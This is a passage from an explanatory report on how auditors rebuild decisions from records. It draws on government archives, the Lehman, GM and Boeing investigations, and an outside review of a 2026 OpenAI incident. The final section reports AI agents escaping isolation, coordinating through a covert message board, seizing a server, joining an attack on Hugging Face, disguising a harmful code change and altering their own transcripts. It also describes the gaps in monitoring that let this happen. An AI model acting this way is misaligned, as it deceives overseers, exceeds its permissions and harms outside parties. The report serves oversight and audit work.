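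A central secretariat numbers every paper, sends it out, and keeps the final version with the minutes. The numbers also let outside researchers request a specific paper when several share a title. For example, the National Archives of Australia (2024) lists several of the late 2003 papers as "Iraq Update", with numbers such as JH03/0216 and JH03/0310.

Richardson thought Australia's secretariat had managed its transfers successfully for many years before 2020. Its main weakness was that it numbered papers without tracking where they were. The transfer checks were also flawed, because they involved vouching without tracing. The Archives compared the contents of each box with a list the department had prepared, so it could not detect a record missing from both. Richardson suggested that the department consider giving the Archives a list of all Cabinet records created, to compare with the list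 of those transferred.

With automatic capture, busy people do not have to decide which emails to file. Under the US National Archives' Capstone approach, an agency selects email accounts by the holder's role and permanently keeps the records in them. The State Department began doing this for senior officials around the Secretary in February 2015 and extended it to about 200 people that September. At a briefing reproduced by ENEWSPF (2016), the department said it was "much better situated" than before, but it gave no measurement of how many records the system saves. Capstone does not capture email on private accounts or messages on phone apps, and junior staff still have to file their own records. Captured email can also be unusable, like the department's older files.

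The remaining gap is the off-channel message, a work message sent through a service that the organisation does not archive. American financial regulators have fined companies heavily for failing to keep these messages. Since 2014, US federal employees who use a private account for official business have had to copy in their official account or forward a complete copy to it within 20 days. An auditor who finds a private message in a recipient's mailbox can therefore test compliance by checking for a copy in the sender's official account, where there should be one.

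Copying or forwarding emails to an official account relies on the sender, and the State Department Office of Inspector General warned that it isn't enough unless the department preserves that account. Clinton's representative had argued that the department already had her emails to officials at their government addresses, to the extent that it kept those officials' records. The department would not have had such copies of her emails to people outside the government.

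An archives authority can also inspect agencies directly. New Zealand's Chief Archivist audits public bodies and follows up on the recommendations. Correspondence released by Archives New Zealand (2021) includes a follow-up to one agency four weeks after its audit letter, and an admission by another that its register of information was still unfinished. The inspections revealed the unfinished register, but the correspondence doesn't show that they could force the agency to complete it. Britain relies more on departments to manage their own records and select which ones to transfer, as Allan explained in *Records Review* (2014). The archive may therefore never learn about a record that a department didn't select.

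Inspectors also need permission to see the records. The head of Australia's National Archives did not hold the clearance needed for the most secret Cabinet papers, so he would have had to rely on his staff in any dispute over whether the department could withhold them.

### Does recording make people write less?

Officials who expect outsiders to read their notes may write fewer of them and settle difficult matters by phone. In the WhatsApp case, the British government similarly argued that disclosure would set a precedent that could inhibit ministers and officials, according to New Law Journal's *Inquiry chair decides relevance* (2023). This was a prediction by a party to the case, but other evidence suggests that the concern is real.

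In 2009 the State Department introduced a tool that let staff archive an email without printing it. The Secretary's office declined to use it, partly because it feared that too many people could read sensitive material. The US Federal Reserve provides a more direct test. In 1993 the members of its interest-rate committee learned that staff had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the Fed began to publish these with a five-year delay. The economists Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members then voiced less disagreement with the chairman. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat also found more conformity, but they judged the overall effect positive and found that less experienced members came better prepared.

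Robert Hazell and colleagues at University College London, however, found little sign in 2010 that Britain's freedom of information law had made officials write less, though officials may not readily admit to avoiding written records. Weak disclosure rules don't guarantee candid records either. The Canadian border agency kept almost no record of how it chose GC Strategies, and it blamed its sparse testing records on the pace of work, not on fear of disclosure.

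Much of the chilling effect probably depends on who will read the record and how soon. Australian law reflects this by opening most Cabinet records to the public after about 20 years but keeping notebooks of what ministers said in meetings closed for about 30. A company could similarly limit access to a sensitive record to a few staff and the auditor. It could also require a short note of each decision, with the approver, date, evidence and any objection, instead of a transcript of the discussion.

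Objections are the hardest part of the record to protect, because auditors need them most and cautious employees are most likely to leave them out. A required field for objections helps only if employees trust that using it won't harm them. Otherwise they will enter "none", and the completed form will mislead the auditor.

### Why these cases came to light

An outsider's question or demand played a part in all four cases: a media query in Australia, a parliamentary motion in Canada, an inquiry's order in Britain and requests from Congress in the United States. Other agencies with equally poor records may never face such a question, so these four cases can't show how common the failures are. The audit surveys are a better guide, despite their faults.

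Case reports are more useful than surveys for tracing how a failure happened. Richardson could follow the missing records from a delayed security check to a forgotten box; in a survey, the same episode would have been one finding. Case reports are weaker evidence that a remedy would have prevented the failure, because nobody investigated a similar agency with a register or automatic record capture for comparison.

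## Company investigations that had to rebuild decisions

Private companies have no equivalent of a national archive or a freedom-of-information office, and outsiders usually get to examine their internal records thoroughly only after a collapse or a fatal accident. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008 and left more documents than anyone could read. General Motors (GM) took 11 years to deal with a dangerous ignition switch, and its parts records did not show the most important design change. Boeing workers left four bolts out of a new airliner, and nobody had made the record that should have prompted someone to put them back.

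### Lehman Brothers and the choice of what to read

In January 2009 a bankruptcy court ordered an examination of Lehman's failure, and Anton Valukas, chairman of the law firm Jenner & Block, became the examiner. In *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010), he estimated that the bank had about three petabytes of email and other electronic documents, or some 350 billion pages.

He began by choosing 281 custodians from a workforce of more than 25,000, and he sent 37 search requests to Alvarez & Marsal, the consulting firm managing what remained of the bank. Each request named custodians and a period, and most also listed search terms. The searches returned 4,437,095 documents, or more than 26 million pages, about one page in every 13,000.

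The first request covered seven people, including the chief financial officer and the treasurer. One search was for "fund" or "cash" within ten words of a term such as "transfer" or "sweep", in messages from August and September 2008. Another request paired words for risk with adjectives such as "toxic" and "chunky". For five people central to the bank's last days, Valukas first asked for every email from 8 to 22 September, with a list of search terms to use if that produced too many.

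ABA Journal's *Jenner & Block Used ‘Stupid’ Search in Sorting Through Lehman E-Mails* reports that about 20 lawyers had to be as imaginative as they could in choosing search terms. "Stupid" was a productive one, probably because people who dislike a decision seldom describe it in the language of a risk policy.

More than 75 contract lawyers, along with Jenner & Block associates, did the first reading and tagged documents by topic. Specialists then read the ones marked relevant. Valukas also collected 701,292 documents from 54 outside sources, including banks, regulators and Lehman's auditor, and the team had time to read about half of them. He needed subpoenas for only six of the sources, though the others knew he could ask for one.

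The reviewers read 93 per cent of the documents that Valukas had collected. That is weak evidence of completeness, because the 34 million pages they read were about 0.01 per cent of Lehman's estimated 350 billion. Valukas was "reasonably confident" that his team had seen most, if not all, of the truly relevant documents from outside sources, but he gave no estimate of recall in his account of the review. Experiments on legal searches have shown that such confidence can be far from the measured result.

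A single search could miss relevant emails, as one from Lehman shows. In a Repo 105 deal, Lehman exchanged securities for cash, promised to buy them back days later, and recorded the deal as a sale to make its published balance sheet look smaller. In August 2007 an employee wrote to a senior colleague that month-end use of Repo 105 should not exceed 120 per cent of the daily average. Valukas's first request included a search for "repo", but only near words such as "transfer" or "pledge", and only from August 2008. The sentence he quotes from the email contains none of those words, and the email was sent a year too early. Neither the sender nor the named recipient was among the seven custodians. A later request covered the recipient's mailbox, which may be how Valukas got the email.

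Other gaps would be harder to notice. If two junior accountants discussed a problem only with each other, and neither was among the 281, their messages stayed in the unread 350 billion pages. Lehman also had some 2,600 computer systems, and Valukas had his financial advisers study only the most promising, according to *Behind the Valukas report into Lehman Brothers*, a blog post. Sorting by topic has a similar weakness, since a reviewer can reject a document that is relevant to a question nobody has asked yet. Alvarez & Marsal ran the searches on its own systems, so a technical mistake could have removed documents before the examiner's team saw them.

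Valukas had some protection against these risks. His team interviewed more than 250 people, according to *The Lehman Examination* in National Litigation Consultants' Review, and the outside sources held their own copies of what Lehman had sent them. He also revised some searches three months after first requesting them. An auditor with a similar volume of records could also draw an elusion sample from the mailboxes of people she did not select.

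### The ignition switch that changed without a new part number

GM hired Valukas in March 2014 to find out why it had taken so long to recall the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars. The ignition switch in these cars could slip out of the "run" position while someone was driving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. Reports at the time linked the defect to at least 13 deaths, and GM's compensation fund later accepted 124 death claims.

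In testimony published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014), Valukas said he had worked much as he had at Lehman, but much faster. He delivered his report to GM's board on 29 May. His team reviewed more than 41 million documents and held more than 350 interviews with over 230 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*. Unlike at Lehman, he worked for the company under investigation and could not issue subpoenas.

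Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) describes two committees, CPIT and VAPIR, that GM created to consider changes to cars already in production. VAPIR included engineers from across the vehicle so that somebody would notice when a fault in one part affected another. The ignition switch had such a fault, which could disable the airbags. The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released* says that engineers took possible solutions to two committees in November 2004 and nothing happened.

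Valukas wrote that GM's ignition switch went through "an astonishing number of committees" (quoted in NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report*, 2014), but he could not identify who had made the decisions. Minutes were scarce, and some employees said they took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any.

Better minutes might not have been enough to reconstruct what happened at GM. Employees spoke of the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan and then did nothing. Accurate minutes of such a meeting would record a decision to act, and an auditor who relied on them alone would wrongly conclude that the plan was carried out. The auditor would also need evidence of who was responsible for the next step and whether that person took it.

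The most consequential missing record was of a change to the ignition switch. In April 2006 Ray DeGiorgio, the GM engineer responsible for the switch, approved a longer spring and plunger, which made the key harder to turn by accident. He did not give the new switch a new part number, so GM's parts records listed the safe and unsafe versions as the same item. GM's investigators later noticed that the airbag failures were concentrated in cars from before the 2008 model year, but they could not explain the pattern because DeGiorgio had told them that no relevant change had been made.

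The explanation came from a lawsuit. Brooke Melton died in Georgia in 2010 when her 2005 Cobalt crashed, and her parents' lawyer hired an engineer, Mark Hood. Hood compared the switch from her car with a replacement from a dealer and found that they had the same part number but springs and plungers of different lengths. When the lawyer asked DeGiorgio about the difference in April 2013, he denied under oath that he knew of any such change. That October, the switch's manufacturer, Delphi, gave GM a document DeGiorgio had signed approving the change. GM announced the first recall in February 2014.

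Hood, who was not an auditor, traced the change starting from the two switches. Even a thorough search of GM's parts database would not have found a second part number. Delphi's files also mattered, because a company that leaves a change out of its own records can't remove it from its supplier's records. An auditor of an AI developer could similarly compare two copies of a model with the same version name, or ask a customer for outputs saved before and after a suspected change.

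GM dismissed 15 employees after the investigation. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), an American campaign group, told Valukas that his report amounted to a corporate defence against criminal charges. It accused him of leaving out documents showing that senior managers considered stalling a safety defect, and of ignoring death and injury reports that had revealed the problem as early as 2004. The group had long criticised GM, and omitting some documents from a review of 41 million doesn't prove bad faith. But readers see only the documents Valukas selected, so they can test his selection only against records held elsewhere.

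### Boeing's missing removal record

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel filling an exit that the airline did not need, came off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as the plane climbed through about 14,800 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. The main account of the investigation is *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates air accidents.

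Four bolts should have stopped the plug from sliding upwards and out of its frame. The bolt holes had none of the damage that bolts would have caused as the plug tore away, so the bolts were already missing. Faint outlines of washers showed that somebody had once installed at least some of the bolts.

Boeing's rules require a removal record whenever workers disturb a part that inspectors have already accepted. The record lists the steps for restoring the part and the inspections it then needs. Investigators found no such record for the door plug when they checked Boeing's production system, and Boeing found none in its other records. The NTSB had to reconstruct the event from tracker entries, emails, text messages, photographs, timecards, badge logs and interviews.

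| When (2023) | What happened | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Spirit AeroSystems, the fuselage supplier, closes the plug with its bolts in place | Spirit's production records |
| 1 September | Boeing staff find five faulty rivets next to the plug | Boeing's production records |
| 17 September, 18:15 | A note warns that any removal needs a removal record first | Tracker entry |
| 18 September, 07:00 | The door manager reports that a mechanic is opening the "door" | Tracker entry |
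| 19 September, 17:09 | The plug is still open after the previous day | Several sources combined |
| 19 September, about 18:39 | The plug is closed, with no hardware in the three visible bolt positions | Photograph in a text message |
| 20 September | An inspector signs off the job that had identified the rivets | Boeing's production records |

The tracker provided the best account of who wanted the plug open and why, although it was a tool for requesting help and Boeing did not count its entries as production records. The photograph was just as valuable, though the people who exchanged it were discussing how to refit the cabin interior. Under the rules, the evidence should have been recorded elsewhere.

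The timeline has small gaps. The NTSB gives 10:53 in one passage and 10:35 in another as the earliest time the plug was certainly open on 18 September. It could not determine the plug's position between 17:10 and 18:38 the next day, which is when somebody closed it.

Investigators never learned who opened the plug, who closed it, or why nobody made a removal record. Badge logs showed that the door manager, a team leader and three of the door team were at the fuselage on the morning the plug was opened. But Boeing's head of quality testified that employees don't usually badge into their normal work area, so investigators could not use the logs to rule out anyone else. The manager said in a written statement that he had no memory of asking for the plug to be opened. The team leader said he knew his crew and that they had not opened it. The only team member who had experience opening these plugs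 was on leave. Boeing had deleted its security video after 30 days, months before the accident.

Boeing was more certain than the evidence allowed. At a press briefing in June 2024, its head of quality said the company knew that the "move crew", who prepare aircraft to leave the factory, had closed the plug. When investigators took her through the timeline at a hearing that August, she agreed that the interviews had not identified who closed it. By then the NTSB had stopped sharing new investigative information with Boeing because the briefing had broken the agency's rules.

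Two of the records that did exist were misleading. On 6 September a contract mechanic recorded that he had replaced the rivets, but a Boeing inspector found that they had only been painted over. Spirit said the mechanic had confused the aircraft with another one. The inspector who signed off the job on 20 September checked that each listed step had a signature but did not look at the aircraft. Since there was no removal record, nothing on her list mentioned the plug.

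The lack of a record was also poor evidence that nobody had touched the plug. Boeing staff had made removal records for plugs on six other aircraft since 2022, so they sometimes followed the rule. But the instructions were more than 50 pages long, and Boeing had revised them 11 times in ten years. They had been involved in 16 regulatory compliance issues between 2018 and 2023, some of which concerned missing removal records. After the accident, federal regulators ordered checks of 171 aircraft of the same type. The bolts were in place on every aircraft inspected, but the checks could not show how many other plugs workers had opened without a record.

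### Controls, holds, fines and monitors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, requires the managers of listed companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting every year. An outside auditor must also give an opinion on the controls of larger companies. An internal control is a check built into a procedure, such as a rule that a second person approves large payments. Managers have to show that these checks happened, so companies already keep dated records of who approved routine decisions.

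A required sign-off for each model release would be an equivalent control if somebody regularly checked a sample of releases for it. Boeing had no regular check that could reliably reveal when a record required by its removal rule was missing.

The Act's main limitation is its scope. GM and Lehman were both subject to it when they made the decisions Valukas examined. GM's decision not to replace a switch was not part of financial reporting, so nobody had to test whether the committee responsible kept minutes. Lehman's use of Repo 105 did concern the accounts, but the controls still failed to stop it. A privately held AI developer is not subject to these requirements.

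A legal hold is an instruction to stop deleting records that may be needed in an investigation or lawsuit. American companies generally have to issue one when they can reasonably foresee litigation, but by then the records may already have been deleted. The Alaska Airlines accident happened 108 days after somebody closed the plug, so a hold issued on the day of the accident would have come more than two months too late to save the video. Companies can keep records of risky steps for longer, but they then have to pay for more storage and hold more personal data about their staff.

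Employees also have to carry out the legal hold. In Epic Games' lawsuit against Google, a federal judge found in 2023 that Google had let each employee decide whether to preserve chats that were otherwise deleted after 24 hours. He let the jury assume that the lost chats would have hurt Google's case. An auditor should therefore check whether the lawyers have issued the hold and ask the IT department whether it has switched off automatic deletion.

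Financial regulators have fined firms for off-channel messages. American brokers must keep their business communications, and in December 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage agreed to pay $125 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission because staff, including supervisors, had discussed business on personal phones and WhatsApp. The bank paid another $75 million to the derivatives regulator. In September 2022 the commission announced penalties of $1.1 billion against 16 more firms. The commission did not have to prove that any message contained evidence of fraud, since failing to keep the messages was itself the offence.

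The fines depend on a law that already requires companies to keep the messages, and fining a company doesn't recover deleted conversations. Staff can also switch to phone calls. The size of the penalties shows how common off-channel messaging was, but not how far it has fallen since.

Prosecutors sometimes require an independent monitor, an outsider who spends several years inside a company checking that it does what it promised. In 2015, GM accepted a monitor for three years when it agreed to pay $900 million to settle a criminal case over the switch. A monitor can watch decisions as people make them and ask for a record before memories fade. But the company pays the monitor, and the public rarely sees the reports, so it is hard to judge how well monitors work.

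Boeing had no monitor when it built the Alaska Airlines aircraft. In 2021 it had settled a federal fraud charge over two earlier 737 MAX crashes, under an agreement that was due to expire two days after the door plug came off. Prosecutors relied on the company's own reports about its compliance. A judge rejected a 2024 plea deal that included a monitor, and the 2025 agreement that replaced it provides for a compliance consultant instead. A monitor might not have noticed one missing removal record, but could have pursued the repeated problems with the removal rules.

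Another remedy is to block work until the record exists. Boeing already had this rule, and the tracker entry of 17 September repeated it the evening before somebody opened the plug. Nothing in the factory enforced it. After the accident Boeing simplified the instructions, added training, and changed its software so that only people with that training can start a removal record. This may improve the records, but an untrained worker can still remove a part without one.

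Two other changes are harder to ignore. Under Boeing's "move ready" process, workers must complete certain milestones before an aircraft goes to the next factory position, unless staff assess the risk and write a plan to reduce it, so even exceptions leave a record. Boeing and Spirit have also designed extra retaining devices for the plug, and workers can't fit the cabin wall over it unless the devices are engaged. In May 2025 Boeing expected to put them on new aircraft in 2026, once regulators had certified the design. A release system could apply the same idea by not serving any model version that has no approval attached.

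### Lawyer-client privilege

Legal privilege can keep an auditor from getting a document even when she knows exactly which one she needs. In the United States, lawyer-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for legal advice, and a related rule protects material prepared for litigation. The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn* (1981) that privilege can cover what employees tell a company's lawyers in an internal investigation, but not the underlying facts. An auditor can therefore ask an engineer what she knew about a switch, but can't demand the memo she wrote to the company's lawyer about it.

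These documents are often the most candid. Between 2010 and 2013, outside lawyers defending GM in crash cases warned its legal department that juries might award punitive damages. Valukas could read those warnings because he was working as GM's lawyer, but an independent auditor would probably have had no right to see them.

GM released Valukas's report even though its cover was marked "Privileged and Confidential". When crash victims asked for his interview notes, a federal judge ruled in 2015 that GM could withhold them. Outsiders can read his conclusions but can't check them against what the witnesses said. The same problem arises when a law firm reviews an AI company and publishes only a summary.

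At Lehman, Alvarez & Marsal ran extra searches for documents that might be privileged and withheld them from Valukas until its lawyers had checked them. To speed up the process, he signed a claw-back agreement to return any privileged document he received by mistake. The lawyers were still checking documents when he finished his report, so he arranged for those released later to be tagged so that readers would know he had not reviewed them.

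When a company withholds documents, an auditor can ask for a privilege log, which lists each document's date, author, recipients and the reason for withholding it. The log may show that a lawyer wrote about a model the day before its release, even though the advice stays secret. The auditor can also use it to spot weak claims, such as a test report labelled privileged only because a lawyer received a copy. If the company and the auditor disagree, a retired judge or another neutral lawyer can read the document and decide whether the claim is valid.

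American courts usually hold that a company gives up lawyer-client privilege over legal advice when it shows that advice to an outside auditor, and people who are suing the company can then demand it too. Courts are more willing to protect material prepared for litigation even after an auditor has seen it, as a federal appeals court did in a 2010 case involving the accounting firm Deloitte. A developer that faces lawsuits may therefore have a good reason to refuse to share its legal advice, even with an auditor it trusts.

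The company can avoid much of this conflict by keeping the decision and the legal advice in separate documents. The decision record then needs to mention only that the approver took legal advice on a given date. Employees may still send their most serious worries only to a lawyer. The auditor can interview them about what they observed, since privilege does not cover the facts, but she has to know whom to interview.

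## The METR and Redwood investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. During the testing, some of its AI agents, which should have been working in isolation, began communicating through an improvised message board. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line.) About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, a week after it ended.

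OpenAI then let three outsiders examine the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what they found and, in unusual detail, how much they could not see. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

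### The terms of access

On 29 July the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test contributed to their behaviour. The first six resemble questions METR had proposed in a general post the day before, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

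The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. They could request data but had no direct access to the company's infrastructure. They also could not query the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use it either. The investigators took no fee but used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models.

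OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. This may be why *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the scope as a single week.

The investigators were free to publish an outline of the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotes in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

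The published report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the text notes a removal. If the investigators and OpenAI had failed to agree on how to describe an important gap, the investigators could have changed that statement so that readers knew something was missing. They had no equivalent right in a separate pilot review at OpenAI that summer, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

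### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

The investigators worked from a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and a set of transcripts. Each transcript logs one agent's actions and written reasoning.

For the first visit, from 29 to 31 July, OpenAI selected about 80 transcripts and supplied part of the board. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and a full copy of the board, but the copy arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

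On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for a broader set of data. They also offered to continue with the data they had, as long as the report described the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing data, saying it would need substantially more time to put the full set together.

During the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators tested how complete their transcripts were by trying to trace 100 random messages from the board to the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators could match only three of these to agents in their set of about 285 transcripts. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and matched six.

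Fifteen messages are too few for a good estimate. Three out of 15 is compatible with a true share of anywhere from 4 to 48 per cent, and six out of 15 with 16 to 68 per cent. OpenAI therefore repeated the test with 2,000 random messages. It narrowed them to about 300 that were clearly about the attack and traced 25 per cent of those to the set. Allowing for authors that the search had overlooked, it estimated the true share at roughly 30 per cent, which means the investigators had been working with a minority of the relevant activity.

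OpenAI sent them this result on 12 August and invited them back. For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, it supplied 1,196 transcripts. According to the report, these were all the transcripts of the two models from the cybersecurity test between 7 and 13 July that contained the message board's address. Together with the earlier set, which partly overlapped, this gave about 1,300 transcripts.

The investigators then traced a new random sample of 100 messages. They found the exact action that produced 93 of them and attributed six more to an agent in the set, leaving one unattributed.

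### Why the first selection misled

OpenAI told the investigators it had assembled the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as the vulnerabilities the agents had used or Hugging Face's web address. Such a search finds agents that took steps the company already knew about, but it can miss an agent that mostly assigned work to others or worked on an earlier project from which the attack grew. Searches for "accident" in Blair and Maron's experiment failed similarly.

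Selecting transcripts by signs of an attack also makes it hard to say how common attacking was. An investigator needs transcripts from the board's users that didn't join in, as well as from those that did, to learn what share joined in or what persuaded them.

The keywords can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's list also included the board's address. The company may have searched only some of its transcripts, or kept only those with several matches. An auditor who receives a selected set should ask for the exact selection rule and a description of the records the company searched.

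Because of these gaps, the investigators were still very unsure after the second visit how sophisticated the agents' coordination was, and they had taken "PHASEONE" in the messages to mean a stage of some project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually belonging to an agent that organised much of the work on the board. With a nearly complete set of messages, they could see who had written and read each one, and put the agents' projects in order.

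The later rule worked better because it relied on a trace that agents would leave whenever they used the board, whatever they wrote about. Its limits are also clear, since it excludes agents that never used the board and anything outside those seven days.

### What one miss in 100 proves

The best estimate from the final test is that agents in the set wrote 99 per cent of the messages, with a 95 per cent interval of 94.6 to almost 100 per cent. Wijk and colleagues put the share at "well over 95%", which is reasonable but slightly stronger than a sample of 100 can support by itself. If only the 93 exact matches are counted, the interval is about 86 to 97 per cent.

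Some of the agents' transcripts in the set were incomplete. Most of the messages that the investigators attributed without finding the exact action came from periods after a transcript had ended early or where it had lost a stretch of activity. Allowing for such losses, the investigators thought they had just over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

The test counts messages, so an agent that wrote hundreds affects the result far more than one that wrote two, and an agent that only read the board has no effect. The sample also left out files and anything the agents sent by other routes. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95 per cent of the agents' unauthorised communication through the same internal software server. The investigators found the figure consistent with what they had seen, but did not check it carefully.

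Even a small missing share can contain something important. The board held about 63,000 messages, not counting files, so 1 per cent is about 630. The test gives no reason to think any of these were crucial, but it can't rule that out.

Both records also came from OpenAI, and comparing the board with the transcripts would not reveal an episode missing from both. Australia's National Archives had the same problem when it checked boxes of Cabinet papers against a list the department had prepared. Nothing suggests that OpenAI removed anything from either record. It attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction. However, agents had altered parts of some transcripts, and the investigators could not rule out having missed other changes.

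Even with these limits, the tracing tests were probably the part of the method most useful to other auditors. A sample of 100 messages was enough to show that something was wrong with the first set, and OpenAI could repeat the test itself. This gave both sides a figure to discuss, rather than only the investigators' suspicion that records were missing.

### Rebuilding the missing times

The transcripts included approximate start and end times for each agent, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not restore them with the time and computing power available. Without those times, the investigators would have struggled to establish which discovery came first or which project led to another.

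They looked for moments when an agent had happened to learn the real time, for example by running a command that displays the date or by receiving a freshly dated reply from a website. Between two such moments, they assumed that every step took equally long. If the known times are *t*₁ and *t*₂, and the second comes *n* steps after the first, the estimate for step *k* is

*t*₁ + (*k* ÷ *n*) × (*t*₂ − *t*₁).

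In a hypothetical example, an agent sees the time at 14:00 and again 40 steps later at 14:20. The formula puts its tenth step at 14:05. But if the first step was a 15-minute wait for a program to finish, the tenth step would have happened at about 14:16.

The investigators tested the method on about 139,000 known times by hiding each one, estimating it from its neighbours, and comparing the estimate with the known time. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes. About 280 were off by more than five minutes, the worst by about nine hours.

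Known times tend to cluster, so this check mostly tested estimates that were easy to make. The investigators warn that estimates may be off by hours where known times are sparse, or near the start or end of a transcript. They also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions they chose. In this sample, the ten known times were correct to within seconds, and the ten estimates to within a few minutes.

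This is accurate enough for an account of events that unfolded over several days, but if a sign-off and a release happened on the same morning, an error of an hour could make the release appear to come first. An auditor who needs to know the order of two particular events should therefore ask for their exact times, as the investigators did for 20 events.

### AI agents that read for the investigators

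Each of the three investigators would have had to read more than 70 transcripts a day to cover them all in six days, and many ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. These analysis agents searched the transcripts, classified behaviour, wrote summaries and selected excerpts for the investigators to read. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

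The analysis agents also made mistakes, some of which the investigators did not notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the analysis was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

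The analysis agents also tended to accept the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description, and the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. Wijk called the analysis "very credulous", as quoted in *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express.

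GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models whose agents took part in the attack, and auditors normally avoid relying on colleagues of the people they are investigating. The investigators saw no specific case in which the model lied to them, but were not confident they would have detected one. Using another developer's model might have reduced this risk, but OpenAI would have had to allow confidential transcripts into a competitor's system or run that system itself.

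The investigators checked some of the work by hand and adjusted their instructions to improve the results. Checking was slow because the excerpts were hard to interpret without their context. The investigators ran 12 searches of the full set for particular kinds of behaviour, but they had too little time to read and use much of the final analysis for three of them.

Some findings depend on the analysis agents more than others. OpenAI found the 1,196 transcripts with a plain text search, which anyone with access to the same logs could repeat. The figure of about 700 attackers depends on an AI model's judgement of what counted as taking part. The stories about individual agents depend most on the analysis agents, because these agents chose and summarised the stories and the investigators could not read deeply enough to verify every one.

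The tracing tests also relied on analysis agents. In the test of the second visit, the first search found three authors and OpenAI's search found six, so the first search's undercount made the set look less complete than it was. A wrong attribution would make the set look more complete than it was. The 93 exact matches in the final test are fairly safe from this error because a person can look up the specific action each one points to. The six looser attributions are less safe.

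Wijk and colleagues believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also say nobody could have done a similar investigation in six days without AI help. Both claims are plausible, and they suggest the team needed more time as well as better tools.

### What the agents did and what the staff decided

The investigators could read the reasoning of more than a thousand agents, logged as the agents worked, but they had no comparable record for the people who ran the tests. None of the seven questions covered what any employee knew, approved or objected to. The agreement also excluded how effective OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies were.

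Yet OpenAI's staff made decisions before the attack that an auditor would want to examine. OpenAI mentions several of them in its own technical report on the incident, published the same day. The investigators did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to check its claims.

According to OpenAI, an internal team had noticed an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access, around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to the cybersecurity test and to agents using an internal software server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents made the server unavailable. A security investigation then found that someone or something had gained administrator control of the server, and OpenAI took it offline.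 By 6 July the company had a new server running with tighter restrictions.

Wijk and colleagues, who rely on OpenAI's account for this period, write that the company approved restarting the experiments on 7 July. OpenAI's report records only that the tests resumed that day. The earliest transcripts that the investigators later studied begin that evening.

| Decision | What OpenAI has reported | What an auditor would still need |
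|---|---|---|
| 27 June: let the test continue | On-call staff advised that stopping it was not required | The alert ticket, the staff's reasons, and the names of those who received the advice |
| 5–6 July: repair the server | It replaced the server and blocked the weaknesses it had found | The security team's findings, and any warning about the message board |
| 7 July: restart the tests | It gave approval, and the tests resumed | The approver's name, the evidence they had read, and any objections |

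Responders identified the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI reports that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate its existence or significance. Both statements can be true if the finding never reached those leaders. A ticket or a handover note could show where it stopped. Without one, an outsider can't tell whether the person who approved the restart knew that agents had been communicating with each other.

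All of these decisions fall within the official dates of the investigation. But the investigators saw only one transcript from before the server was replaced on 6 July. OpenAI assured them that no critical step was missing from the days in between, an assurance that an auditor would class as an attestation.

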